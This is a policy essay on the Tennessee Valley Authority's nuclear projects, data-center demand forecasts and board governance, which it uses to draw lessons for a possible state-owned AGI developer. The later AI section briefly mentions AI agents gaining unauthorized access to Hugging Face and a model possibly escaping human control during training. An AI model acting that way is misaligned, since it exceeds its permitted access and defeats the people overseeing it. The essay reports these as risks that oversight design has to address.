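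TVA still has the site. Its draft *Bellefonte Site Preparation Environmental Assessment* proposes clearing and testing 73 undeveloped acres, where TVA had once considered building the new Westinghouse reactors, for a possible power plant of some other kind. Local leaders want a gas plant in the same county, and in May 2026 TVA's chief executive, Skaggs, who had led the review of Watts Bar 2, did not rule one out, according to *Browns Ferry veteran Mike Skaggs named permanent CEO of TVA* (Everett, 2026).

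### What the newer checks did

By 2007 TVA had several checks it had lacked when it ordered its first reactors. One of these, a larger board, made less difference than its supporters had hoped. The old three-member board had approved Browns Ferry 1, the only one of the three projects to come in near its estimate, while the nine-member board unanimously approved Watts Bar 2 on the basis of an unfinished study. The new directors were part-time and, unlike the old ones, did not run the agency themselves, but they depended on its managers for information. On June 23, 2011, the board's nuclear committee heard that Watts Bar 2 would miss its targets, three days after TVA's managers had admitted it at a public NRC meeting.

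The Inspector General's office recommended that TVA and its board consider hiring construction experts who would report directly to the board. TVA instead revived an internal review group that would report to the nuclear committee. A site manager would have found outside experts harder to turn away than an internal group, provided the board had insisted on their access.

Public resource plans helped most at Bellefonte. In the late 1970s TVA's directors defended their reactors without releasing the forecast behind them. In 2015, more than a year before the auction, TVA published a draft plan that left Bellefonte out, so anyone could compare the project with expected demand. GAO had been requesting something close to this since 1978. But TVA writes these plans itself, and in 2012 Skaggs cited one as a reason to finish Watts Bar 2. A plan may show that a region needs more power without revealing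 that the estimate for a particular reactor is wrong.

The Inspector General's office probably did more than anyone else outside TVA's management to force TVA to tell the truth about Watts Bar 2. It saw in 2010 that the project had deeper problems and briefed executives in mid-2011, and managers admitted the delay soon afterward. Its full report came in May 2012, six weeks after TVA announced the new budget. This was late, though GAO's test of Watts Bar 1 came even later in that project. Managers had kept the most important documents from the office for at least a year.

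The 2004 law that enlarged TVA's board also required TVA to file the regular financial reports required of public companies, but this came too late to affect the decision on Browns Ferry 1. In its quarterly report of February 3, 2012, TVA told investors that Watts Bar 2 was "experiencing challenges with schedule and costs." It blamed low productivity and the expected cost of new rules after Fukushima. Two months later it admitted that its estimate had been wrong from the start.

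## 2019–2026: Clinch River and the forecast of data-center demand

In 2015 TVA saw no need for another large plant like Bellefonte for at least 20 years. In August 2026 its board approved a plan under which the region would need another 11 to 32 gigawatts of capacity by 2040, equal to between nine and 27 reactors of Bellefonte's size (TVA 2026). Most of the expected growth in demand comes from data centers. TVA's new nuclear program is still a tiny part of its response to this demand. By the fall of 2026 it had a permit for one 300-megawatt (0.3-gigawatt) reactor and no date for starting work.

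### One small reactor

The reactor would stand beside the Clinch River near Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on federal land that TVA manages. In 2019 the NRC approved the site for a nuclear plant, its first site approval for a small modular reactor, according to BIC Magazine's *NRC approves construction of Tennessee small modular nuclear reactor*. Supporters of these reactors, which produce up to about 300 megawatts, expect them to be faster, cheaper and simpler to build than full-size ones. TVA chose the BWRX-300, a boiling-water design from GE Vernova Hitachi with about a quarter the capacity of a Browns Ferry unit.

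TVA applied for a construction permit in May 2025. The NRC began its review that July, finished its safety evaluation in June 2026 and held a hearing in Oak Ridge in August. It approved the permit on September 29, which was four months ahead of schedule, according to its *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). "Four months ahead of schedule is what the new NRC looks like," NRC chairman Ho Nieh said.

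The NRC, the only outside body that had ever kept TVA's reactors shut, was under pressure to hurry because President Donald Trump had ordered faster approvals. A quick review can still be careful, and the NRC's staff found that the application met every requirement. Inspectors also spent five days in June examining TVA's quality assurance for the project (NRC, *Quality Assurance Implementation Inspection Report*, 2026). But TVA's worst safety problems had arisen during construction and operation, and a construction permit cannot settle whether TVA will build and run the plant safely. TVA still needs an operating license before it can load fuel, so the NRC will have another chance to refuse.

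TVA has been more cautious than in 1966, when it ordered two reactors before applying for a permit. It was still "evaluating" new nuclear plants in May 2026 (TVA 2026), and it had set no construction date when it received the permit, according to T&D World's *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor*. It can also watch its partner Ontario Power Generation, which is further along with the same design in Canada. TVA expects to open the Clinch River reactor in December 2033, more than seven years after the permit, whereas in 1970 it allowed six years for a reactor almost four times the size.

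The permit covers one reactor, but TVA has planned for up to four at the site, according to Utility Dive's *Advancing nuclear amid a ‘historic’ gas build*. The Western Journal's *AI's Power Hunger Was Just Given a Nuclear Answer* reported that TVA also wants its work there to speed up projects using the same reactor design with Indiana Michigan Power, a private utility, and the developer Elementl. TVA has separate agreements with Google and the reactor company Kairos, and with the developer ENTRA1. Partners could reduce the financial risk that TVA used to carry alone, but only if their contracts make them pay part of any cost overrun.

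### Who would pay for an overrun

BIC Magazine gives the cost of Clinch River only as "billions." Because the reactor is so small, each billion dollars adds about $3,300 per kilowatt. At $2 billion, it would cost about $6,700 per kilowatt, compared with $5,800 at Watts Bar 1, though the older figure would be higher if adjusted for three decades of inflation.

In December 2025 the Department of Energy selected TVA for an award of up to $400 million, or about $1,300 per kilowatt, to which TVA must add its own money. The award is capped, so TVA would bear any overrun unless a supplier or partner had agreed to share it or the federal government provided more. TVA gets most of its money from customers, so they would probably pay. If a $2 billion budget doubled, the extra cost would be close to the $2.2 billion overrun at Watts Bar 2, for about a quarter of the capacity.

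Under the 1959 law, TVA's power business was supposed to be funded by its revenue and bonds, but federal help has become significant again. In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced another $250 million for 84 grid projects in TVA's region, subject to final agreements, according to Shanghai Metals Market. TVA also qualified for just over $400 million in tax credits over three years, the first in its history. This money lowers the cost to customers but gives no one outside TVA a vote on its plants. The department wants small reactors running in the early 2030s, so it has little reason to argue for waiting.

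The Inspector General's office has audited one part of the spending, a contractor's bills for the permit application (*TVA OIG's Contract For Construction Permit Application*). Such an audit can show whether the contractor overcharged, but not whether TVA needs the reactor.

### A range in place of one growth rate

In 1970 TVA assumed that demand would keep growing 8 percent a year and planned plants to match. Its planners now estimate what the system would need under several scenarios, each with different assumptions about factors like the economy and the number of new data centers. The range of 11 to 32 gigawatts comes from this kind of planning.

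The range implies much slower growth than TVA expected in 1970. TVA's seven reactors make up about a fifth of its capacity, so the total is roughly 39 gigawatts. Adding 11 gigawatts in 14 years would mean growth of 1.8 percent a year, and adding 32 would mean 4.4 percent. Growth would be slower if some of the new plants replace old ones. But because the system is now larger, the high end is slightly more than the 30 gigawatts that Wagner, then chairman, told senators TVA would have to start building in the 1970s.

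A range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number would, but TVA's forecast range is 21 gigawatts wide, more than half of its current generating capacity, so almost any construction program would fit inside it. Much therefore depends on how TVA decides when to move its plans from the low end toward the high end. In the early 1980s it also had low, medium and high forecasts, and it planned its plants around the high one. It would run less risk now by building for the low end and adding plants as customers sign long-term contracts.

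TVA has better evidence of growth than it had in 1970 because it can point to customers who are already buying power. Data centers made up about 10 percent of its load in 2025, according to WHQR's *TVA welcomes data centers, but at a price* (2026). Their purchases drove a $220 million rise in TVA's net income over the first nine months of fiscal 2026, according to DiGangi's *Data center power sales drive $220M increase in TVA's net income* (2026). DiGangi's *TVA considers up to 26 GW of gas-fired generation* (2026) reported that by June demand was growing faster than the main forecast in TVA's draft plan.

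Electricity sales for the full year rose less dramatically, by 2.4 percent, according to figures in EconoTimes' *TVA Posts 56% Net Income Gain as Fiscal 2026 Revenue Climbs 4%* (2026). Hot weather contributed, as cooling degree days, a measure of the need for air conditioning, rose by 10.3 percent. Shober's *TVA Is Cash Rich, Still Wants Congress to Raise Its Debt Limit* quotes TVA's finance chief, Tom Rice, telling the board in November that sales had been below budget. Growth of 2.4 percent is nearer the low end of the range, but one year is weak evidence because a single large data center can change the total when it opens.

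That also makes the forecast fragile. The government's uranium plants once took far less power from TVA than they had contracted for. Data centers have many owners, but they depend on the same industry. Elon Musk's xAI has a campus in the region with at least 2 gigawatts of power and has leased about 15 percent of its computing capacity to the AI company Anthropic through 2029, according to WKMS's *Will utility bills rise from data centers?* (2026). That lease will end about four years before Clinch River is due to open. Data centers may also buy less from TVA than their size suggests. xAI gets most of its power from its own gas turbines, and TVA has indicated that other owners could bring their own supply too.

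### If the load does not come

TVA plans to meet most of the growth with gas, and its June draft allowed for up to 26 gigawatts of it. Relying on gas makes a forecasting mistake less dangerous than in the 1970s, because gas plants take less time to build than reactors and TVA can wait longer before committing to them. An idle gas plant also burns no fuel.

TVA would still have to pay for such a plant. It borrowed $2 billion for its new 1,450-megawatt gas plant at Cumberland, the largest such financing in its history according to Marcellus Drilling News' *TVA Fires Up 1,450 MW Cumberland Plant* (2026). If that sum covers the whole cost, the plant cost about $1,380 per kilowatt. The table uses this price to show what it would cost TVA to build for more than 11 gigawatts if it needed only 11. It assumes 5 percent interest and spreads the cost over 30 years.

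| New capacity built | Surplus | Cost of surplus | First year's charge | Share of 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 GW | None | None | None | None |
| 21.5 GW | 10.5 GW | $14.5 billion | $1.2 billion | 8.5 percent |
| 32 GW | 21 GW | $29 billion | $2.4 billion | 17 percent |

Building the 10.5-gigawatt surplus as reactors, at $2 billion for each 300 megawatts, would cost nearly five times as much. TVA could reduce any surplus by closing old coal plants, which is a reason to keep them running for now rather than replace them.

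The board approved a separate rate for data centers on August 20, 2026, to protect other customers. Starting in October, data centers would pay about 10 percent more, phased in over three years, plus an additional charge for loads above 5 megawatts. TVA spokesman Scott Brooks told WHQR that TVA welcomed economic development but not at the expense of people paying their power bills.

Critics mainly object that a higher price protects other customers only while the data center stays open. Stephen Smith, director of the environmental group Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, said 10 percent was "no guarantee" against costs spreading to everyone else. His colleague Maggie Shober pointed out that TVA had not explained what would happen to a power plant if the data center it served closed.

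A data center that draws 90 megawatts on average and 100 at its peak would pay about $65 million a year at TVA's average price, which is probably more than a large customer pays. The 10 percent increase would add $6.5 million a year. A gas plant to serve the data center would cost about $138 million. If the data center closed after five years, it would have paid about $33 million extra, but $115 million of the plant's cost would remain. TVA could sell the power to other customers if demand were still growing. If other data centers were closing too, TVA would need large upfront charges or contracts with minimum payments to cover the gap.

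TVA's board was the only body that could have demanded such terms. According to WKMS, a TVA official showed the directors a single slide on the new rate at the August meeting, and they approved the rate without asking a question. They advanced the resource plan within minutes of that vote. They may have received more detail in private, but the public could not check the calculation.

### Nine months without a quorum

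The board had only recently regained the power to vote. It needs five directors for a quorum, and it went about nine months without one after Trump dismissed several directors in 2025, according to Beecher Local's *TVA reports solid financial results, acknowledges resource plan delays* (2026). During that time, TVA could run its plants and continue programs the board had already approved, but it could not start major new programs or change strategy. Four new directors restored the quorum early in 2026, TVA said.

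The board had probably lost its quorum by the time TVA applied for the Clinch River permit, counting back from January 2026. Managers could continue the project under earlier approvals, but the board could not vote to reconsider it. The lack of a quorum can therefore weaken supervision of projects already approved, as well as delay new ones.

The President remade TVA's board by dismissing directors instead of waiting for their terms to end, and in February 2026 the new board reversed plans to close coal plants, including the one at Cumberland. Keeping the plants gives TVA spare capacity while it finds out how many data centers will come. But they pollute, and TVA estimates that Cumberland's will probably need more than $730 million in maintenance. The dismissals gave the White House more influence over TVA's policy, but they did not give an independent reviewer power over its spending.

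The board could lose its quorum again on January 3, 2027. Two directors whose terms ended in May 2026 can stay only until the new congressional session begins that day, and their departure would leave four directors, according to WIVK's *TVA Board Faces Potential Quorum Crisis as Two Members Near Departure* (2026). Trump had renominated one and chosen a replacement for the other, but the Senate committee had not scheduled hearings by early November.

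TVA's chief executive, Don Moul, announced his retirement in April 2026, and Skaggs came out of retirement to replace him, at first temporarily. Everett reported that on November 12 the board made Skaggs's appointment permanent and split the job in two. Skaggs would advise the board on strategy and large investments, while Rice would run daily operations as president. Rice also stayed on as chief financial officer, so the same person now manages TVA's operations and reports on what they cost.

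### Twelve unplanned outages

While TVA was preparing to build a new reactor, all seven of its existing ones had outages between July 2024 and August 2025. At least 12 of the outages were unplanned, according to a WPLN News review of NRC data. The longest lasted 11 months and began when the main generator failed at Sequoyah 2. On June 24, 2025, the day after that reactor returned to service, the whole plant shut down because of a water shortage during a heat wave. TVA asked residents to use less electricity but did not tell them that reactors were offline. Its top nuclear official, Tim Rausch, resigned two weeks later.

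The outages were expensive, but none directly involved the reactors, so this was nothing like the safety crisis of 1985. Nuclear power's share of TVA's electricity fell from its usual level of about 40 percent to 31 percent over nine months, the lowest since 2007, and TVA replaced more than 90 percent of the lost power with fossil fuels. TVA at first denied that this had affected bills, but later acknowledged that the outages had raised its fuel costs, which affect what customers pay.

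No state commission could look into whether better maintenance would have avoided the expense. The plants recovered somewhat the next year, when better availability across TVA's fleet partly offset higher gas and wholesale power prices.

### The debt ceiling after 47 years

TVA's debt was $24 billion at the end of its fiscal year in September 2026, $1 billion less than it had projected. Congress still limits TVA's bonds to $30 billion, the figure it set in 1979, and the United States still does not guarantee them, as TVA's *Debt and Other Obligations* states. Inflation has since cut the limit's real value by more than three-quarters, with much the same effect as the lower ceiling GAO suggested in 1982.

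The remaining $6 billion would pay for only about 4.3 gigawatts of gas plants at Cumberland's price. TVA can also spend its earnings, but its net income was $2.1 billion in fiscal 2026, and it spent $4.9 billion on plant and equipment that year. Building toward the high end of its plan would almost certainly require a higher ceiling.

In November TVA asked the outgoing Congress to raise its borrowing limit. Shober called the urgency "contrived," saying TVA had plenty of room left and more income than expected. She accepted that TVA might need an increase eventually but wanted Congress to consider it openly. The size of the increase matters as much as its timing, because after a small one TVA would soon have to return to Congress with evidence that the data centers had arrived.

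In December, Congress passed a bill that speeds up permits for energy projects by amending the main environmental laws and limiting some lawsuits, according to The Asian Age's *US Congress Passes Trump-Backed Energy Reform Bill Amid Democratic Opposition*. The bill also makes data centers pay for their own grid upgrades. That should spare other customers some of the cost of new power lines, but they might still have to pay for a power plant that TVA built for a data center that later closed. If the outgoing Congress doesn't change TVA's debt ceiling, the agency will have to make its case to a new Congress in January, when Democrats will control both houses.

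## What the TVA record can teach about a state-owned AI developer

Private companies own the data centers behind TVA's latest forecast, but some people want the government to build advanced AI itself, or expect that it will. They usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project," according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Such a project could, like TVA, become a powerful public body that few outsiders can stop.

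### Proposals from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. According to Cowan's *The Soldier's Servant*, the commission wanted the executive branch to have authority to sign multiyear contracts. It also wanted money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Defense Department's highest priority rating, which moves a contract ahead of a supplier's other orders.

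Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, proposed that the government build its own data centers and AI models alongside private ones and regulate the private companies like utilities. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would turn the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them. (Anthropic makes the Claude models.)

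*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how to make such a project safer, but takes no position on whether the government should run one.

| Proposal | Money | Control | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Commission | Federal funds and multiyear contracts | Executive branch, working through companies | None specified |
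| Sitaraman and Pascal | Public funds | Public agencies, alongside private companies | Congress, courts and the media |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Federal, possibly through a defense contract | One national project, with a board that can refuse to let it proceed | Existing federal auditors, perhaps with a special Inspector General |
| Schneier and Sanders | Congress for research; users' fees for computing | Public laboratories and local or regional computing utilities | Congress for research; strict regulation of fees |

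Others want the government to own shares. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the major AI companies, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, written by an opponent of the idea. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that President Trump said he "might" take stakes in the two companies. His model was the government's purchase of about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, without a board seat. A similar stake would give the government a share of the profits but little control, and might give it a reason not to restrain the company.

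*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists who should run a national AI project among the questions that still need research. Some writers reject the idea of such a project altogether, as the R Street Institute does in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim uses TVA as a model. Congress turned down Henry Ford's bid for the government's dam and factories at Muscle Shoals and later kept the power in public hands through TVA. Kim thinks this shows that a country need not hand over a new technology to private companies. But he draws on the dams and does not mention the reactors, which are a better guide to what can go wrong when a public body takes on an expensive and dangerous technology.

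TVA's failures do not rule out public ownership, however. The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Tennessee Valley Authority* summarizes an argument by three energy policy experts that TVA's "decidedly mixed" record comes from design choices that Congress could fix. If they are right, a state AI developer could avoid at least some of TVA's mistakes.

### The builder's forecast

TVA forecast how much electricity its region would need, then built reactors to meet the forecast. A state AI developer would have to predict how capable its next model would be and how soon a rival such as China might build something similar. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that staff inside the project track foreign progress and estimate the risk of each new model. She would separate the people who estimate risks from those who manage them, but both groups would work for the project.

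An AI project's forecasts could be even harder to correct than TVA's. TVA could eventually compare its predictions with the electricity it sold, but a government may never learn how close a rival's secret program was, so officials could go on believing that they had to hurry.

In 1976 TVA argued that a power shortage would do much more harm than building too early. Supporters of an AI race can similarly argue that losing would be much worse than moving too fast. Both arguments depend on forecasts by people who want to build.

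In 1970, TVA could point out that it had underestimated demand more often than it had overestimated it, but its forecasts still proved too high once growth slowed. AI forecasters who argue that progress has recently outpaced expectations could be wrong in the same way. In AI, however, the two kinds of error have different consequences. A forecast that is too high mostly wastes money, as it did at TVA, while one that is too low could leave the developer with a dangerous system it has not yet learned to control. An outside forecaster would therefore need to check for both errors.

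### Revenue and credit

The way the government funded a state AI developer would determine whether Congress voted on its money each year. A project like the Manhattan Project would depend on appropriations, which Congress could refuse. Multiyear contracts would weaken that power, and a developer that sold its services might eventually need no appropriations.

The computing utilities that Schneier and Sanders propose would most resemble TVA, because they would charge users and raise capital for new equipment. Schneier and Sanders want strict regulation of the fees, which TVA has never had. They also call OpenAI and Anthropic "too valuable to let die." If lenders believed that about a state developer, they would have as little reason to examine its plans as TVA's lenders had.

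Private developers can also commit themselves to enormous spending. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic has reportedly promised to spend at least $518 billion on computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of it, or roughly $414 billion. That portion is nearly 14 times TVA's debt ceiling. The article argues that such commitments create a powerful incentive against any pause. A government that took over the company would probably inherit both the contracts and the incentive.

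A state-owned AI developer could not delay recording its losses for as long as TVA did with its unfinished reactors, which it counted as assets for decades. An AI model loses its value within months, when a better one appears. Data centers and power contracts last longer, so it would be easier to delay recording losses on them.

### Prices and captive customers

TVA's power to set its own prices is the part of its record that applies least to AI, because AI customers can switch suppliers much more easily than TVA's distributors could. Schneier and Sanders argue that the leading models perform alike and free competitors are only a few months behind. A state developer that charged too much would lose business, as long as the government let its rivals operate.

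Some versions of a national AI project would keep other developers from competing with it. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a successful project would probably have to prevent unauthorized AI development. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private companies' supplies for national defense, to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a leading model. She notes that experts dispute whether the law allows this.

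A developer protected this way would have captive customers, many of them probably federal agencies. Low prices would then be a poor way to judge it, as they were at TVA.

### Safety staff who can stop the work

TVA's Nuclear Safety Review Staff could investigate and advise but could not shut down a reactor, and in 1986 the board put them under the manager whose program they reviewed. A state AI developer could easily repeat this arrangement.

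Hastings-Woodhouse's design would give safety staff much more power. Any technical employee who feared an imminent and extreme danger could halt a training run, the long computation that produces a model. The employee might have to justify the halt within an hour, and extending it would require approval from increasingly senior people. Before training could resume, the developers would have to give the board a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough. They would also need the board's approval at several other points, such as before training began and before they used a new model in their own research. Each board approval would require a large majority, such as two-thirds.

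Giving a board legal power does not guarantee independent review. TVA's directors also got their authority from Congress, and the President and Senate chose them, but they ran the building program. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to avoid this by requiring technical expertise on her proposed AI board and limiting it, as far as possible, to safety questions. One of her models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants. The department must respond to that board's recommendations but can reject them, whereas the AI board's decisions would be binding.

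The law would also have to specify what happens when the board cannot vote. TVA went about nine months without a quorum after the 2025 dismissals, and its managers continued projects the board had already approved. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, an AI project without a working board should have to stop at its next checkpoint. This default is safer, but it would let a President or Senate stall the project by leaving seats empty.

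### Reviewers who arrive late

GAO published its test of Watts Bar 1 after TVA had spent over 90 percent of the money. Outsiders have also often examined AI models after developers had built them. In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine leading models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

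A review at that point may miss the most dangerous period. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that someone could steal a model while the developer is using it only internally, and that a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control during training. She would therefore start the checks before training, just as an effective review of TVA would have started before TVA ordered a reactor.

She also doubts that GAO or an ordinary Inspector General has the technical knowledge to judge such a project. TVA's experience suggests that knowledge would not be enough. GAO understood TVA's forecasts but could only advise, and at Watts Bar 2 managers kept critical reports from an Inspector General's office that already suspected trouble. A specialist auditor of an AI project would need the right to see internal documents immediately and would need to report to someone who could stop the work.

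Prudence reviews had some effect even when they came late, because a commission could make shareholders pay for a utility's mistakes. A state-owned AI developer would have no private shareholders to bear the loss, and money could not repair the damage from the worst accidents.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI develops much faster than reactors are built. Binding new fire rules took effect almost six years after the Browns Ferry fire. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a large number of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. An inquiry that took as long as those into TVA would be examining systems that the developer had since replaced several times.

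The faster pace of AI development also has an advantage for reviewers, because each new model gives them another chance to refuse. Congress voted on TVA's debt ceiling only four times while TVA was planning and building its 17 reactors. Pausing a training run is also technically simple and does not leave a half-finished plant with little other use.

Secrecy would make a state AI project much harder to monitor. The public learned about TVA's failures from open hearings, audits and letters to the NRC. A project to build AGI would probably keep much of such information secret. If it came under the Defense Department, the department's Inspector General would still send Congress regular reports, but officials could remove sensitive parts from the public versions.

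Sitaraman and Pascal expect public AI to receive more oversight from Congress, courts and the media than private AI does. TVA's nuclear program lends little support to that claim. The press did useful work, but Congress seldom looked closely at the program, and the courts had little basis for overruling the board.

TVA's wasted spending is also a weak comparison for the most serious AI risks. Customers could repay the almost $5 billion spent on eight cancelled reactors, however unfairly, but nobody could compensate the public for a catastrophe that killed millions or left people unable to control the systems they had built. The risk of a reactor meltdown is a closer parallel, and the government required a license first rather than relying on compensation alone.

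An AI developer would also worry about rivals more than TVA did. No other utility gained a dangerous lead when Sequoyah was shut for three years, but a state AI project that paused might fear that a foreign government or private company would overtake it. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single national project could at least apply one set of limits without American companies racing to get around them. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that a national project could alarm other countries, which might fear that its owner would use the technology against them. It proposes a US-led partnership with allies, in which several decision-makers would share control.

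The largest gap is that AI has no regulator like the NRC. The NRC was slow to act against TVA, but it could keep a reactor shut until TVA produced satisfactory evidence. Common Dreams points out that no American authority has comparable licensing power over the most advanced AI.

Congress could create an outside regulator for a state-owned AI developer, but its inspectors would have less evidence for judging safety than the NRC's. The NRC expects a reactor designer to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks developers cannot yet make a full safety case for AI much more advanced than today's. She concludes that a project that took such a requirement seriously would probably have to pause.

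### The checks in place in late 2026

On September 29, 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behavior, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have independent board committees review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts notes.

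The companies met administration officials on December 3 and set some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The table compares the accord and two government measures with the nearest equivalents at TVA.

| Check | Status in early December 2026 | Power to stop work | Nearest equivalent at TVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Companies to form one by December 31 | Whatever the company gives it | Nuclear Safety Review Staff |
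| External auditor | Companies to hire one by December 31 | None under the accord | Outside accounting firm |
| Independent board committee | Companies aim to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 | Can enforce corrections inside the company | TVA board's nuclear committee |
| Government review before release | Voluntary since June | None, since it is voluntary | None; NRC licenses are compulsory |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation of unfair or deceptive practices | Under way | Possibly through the courts | None |

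The auditors will work for the companies they examine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though she has a commercial interest in strict standards because her firm sells this kind of assessment. In 1995 the firm that audited TVA's accounts was also advising TVA on its case to Congress.

Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. They could notice a problem much earlier than an auditor who visits once a year. But the Inspector General's staff sat in on meetings about Watts Bar 2 from October 2007, and managers kept telling them that the difficulties were normal. To do better, evaluators will need access to internal records and permission to publish what they find.

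Some of these checks might disappear if the government took over an AI company. Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, but states generally cannot regulate a federal body unless Congress lets them. State commissions could not regulate TVA for much the same reason. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices business practices, would probably have no authority over a federal agency either. A law nationalizing an AI company would need to replace these checks.

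Congress had done little more by late November. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called on it to pause advanced AI development urgently, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, is considering how existing liability law applies to AI companies. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

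### The case for keeping politicians at a distance

Some people would want a state AI developer to be at least as independent as TVA. A President who controlled the most capable AI could use it to watch opponents or help allies. The risk is realistic, because the government has already tried to pressure a private developer, Anthropic. During a contract dispute in early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned the company that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. A corporation with its own income and directors serving long terms might find it easier to refuse an improper order.

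TVA's record gives this argument some support. Politicians often pressed it to build faster or to keep building. Senator Stennis questioned its decision to defer Yellow Creek 1, and *America's Nuclear Renaissance* (Office of Senator Hagerty, 2025) told TVA's interim chief executive not to let "analysis paralysis" delay a small reactor. TVA's board cancelled eight reactors despite local and political pressure, and might have found that harder if it had depended on Congress for each year's money.

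But the same independence had let the board order too many reactors, and it did not protect TVA from a determined President. In 2025 the White House fired board members and demanded the chief executive's resignation, according to Energy Central's *TVA rallies as MAGA figures raise idea of privatization*. The new board then reversed plans to close coal plants. TVA therefore needed both more routine review and more protection from sudden political control.

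Independence would make more sense for an AI developer's reviewers than for the developer itself. The NRC had such independence from TVA. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan is a step toward this because it lets the President stop training immediately but leaves the decision to resume to the board. A President could then halt the project but not order it to take a risk that the board had rejected. This would work only if the President could not dismiss the board's members as easily as he dismissed TVA's directors.
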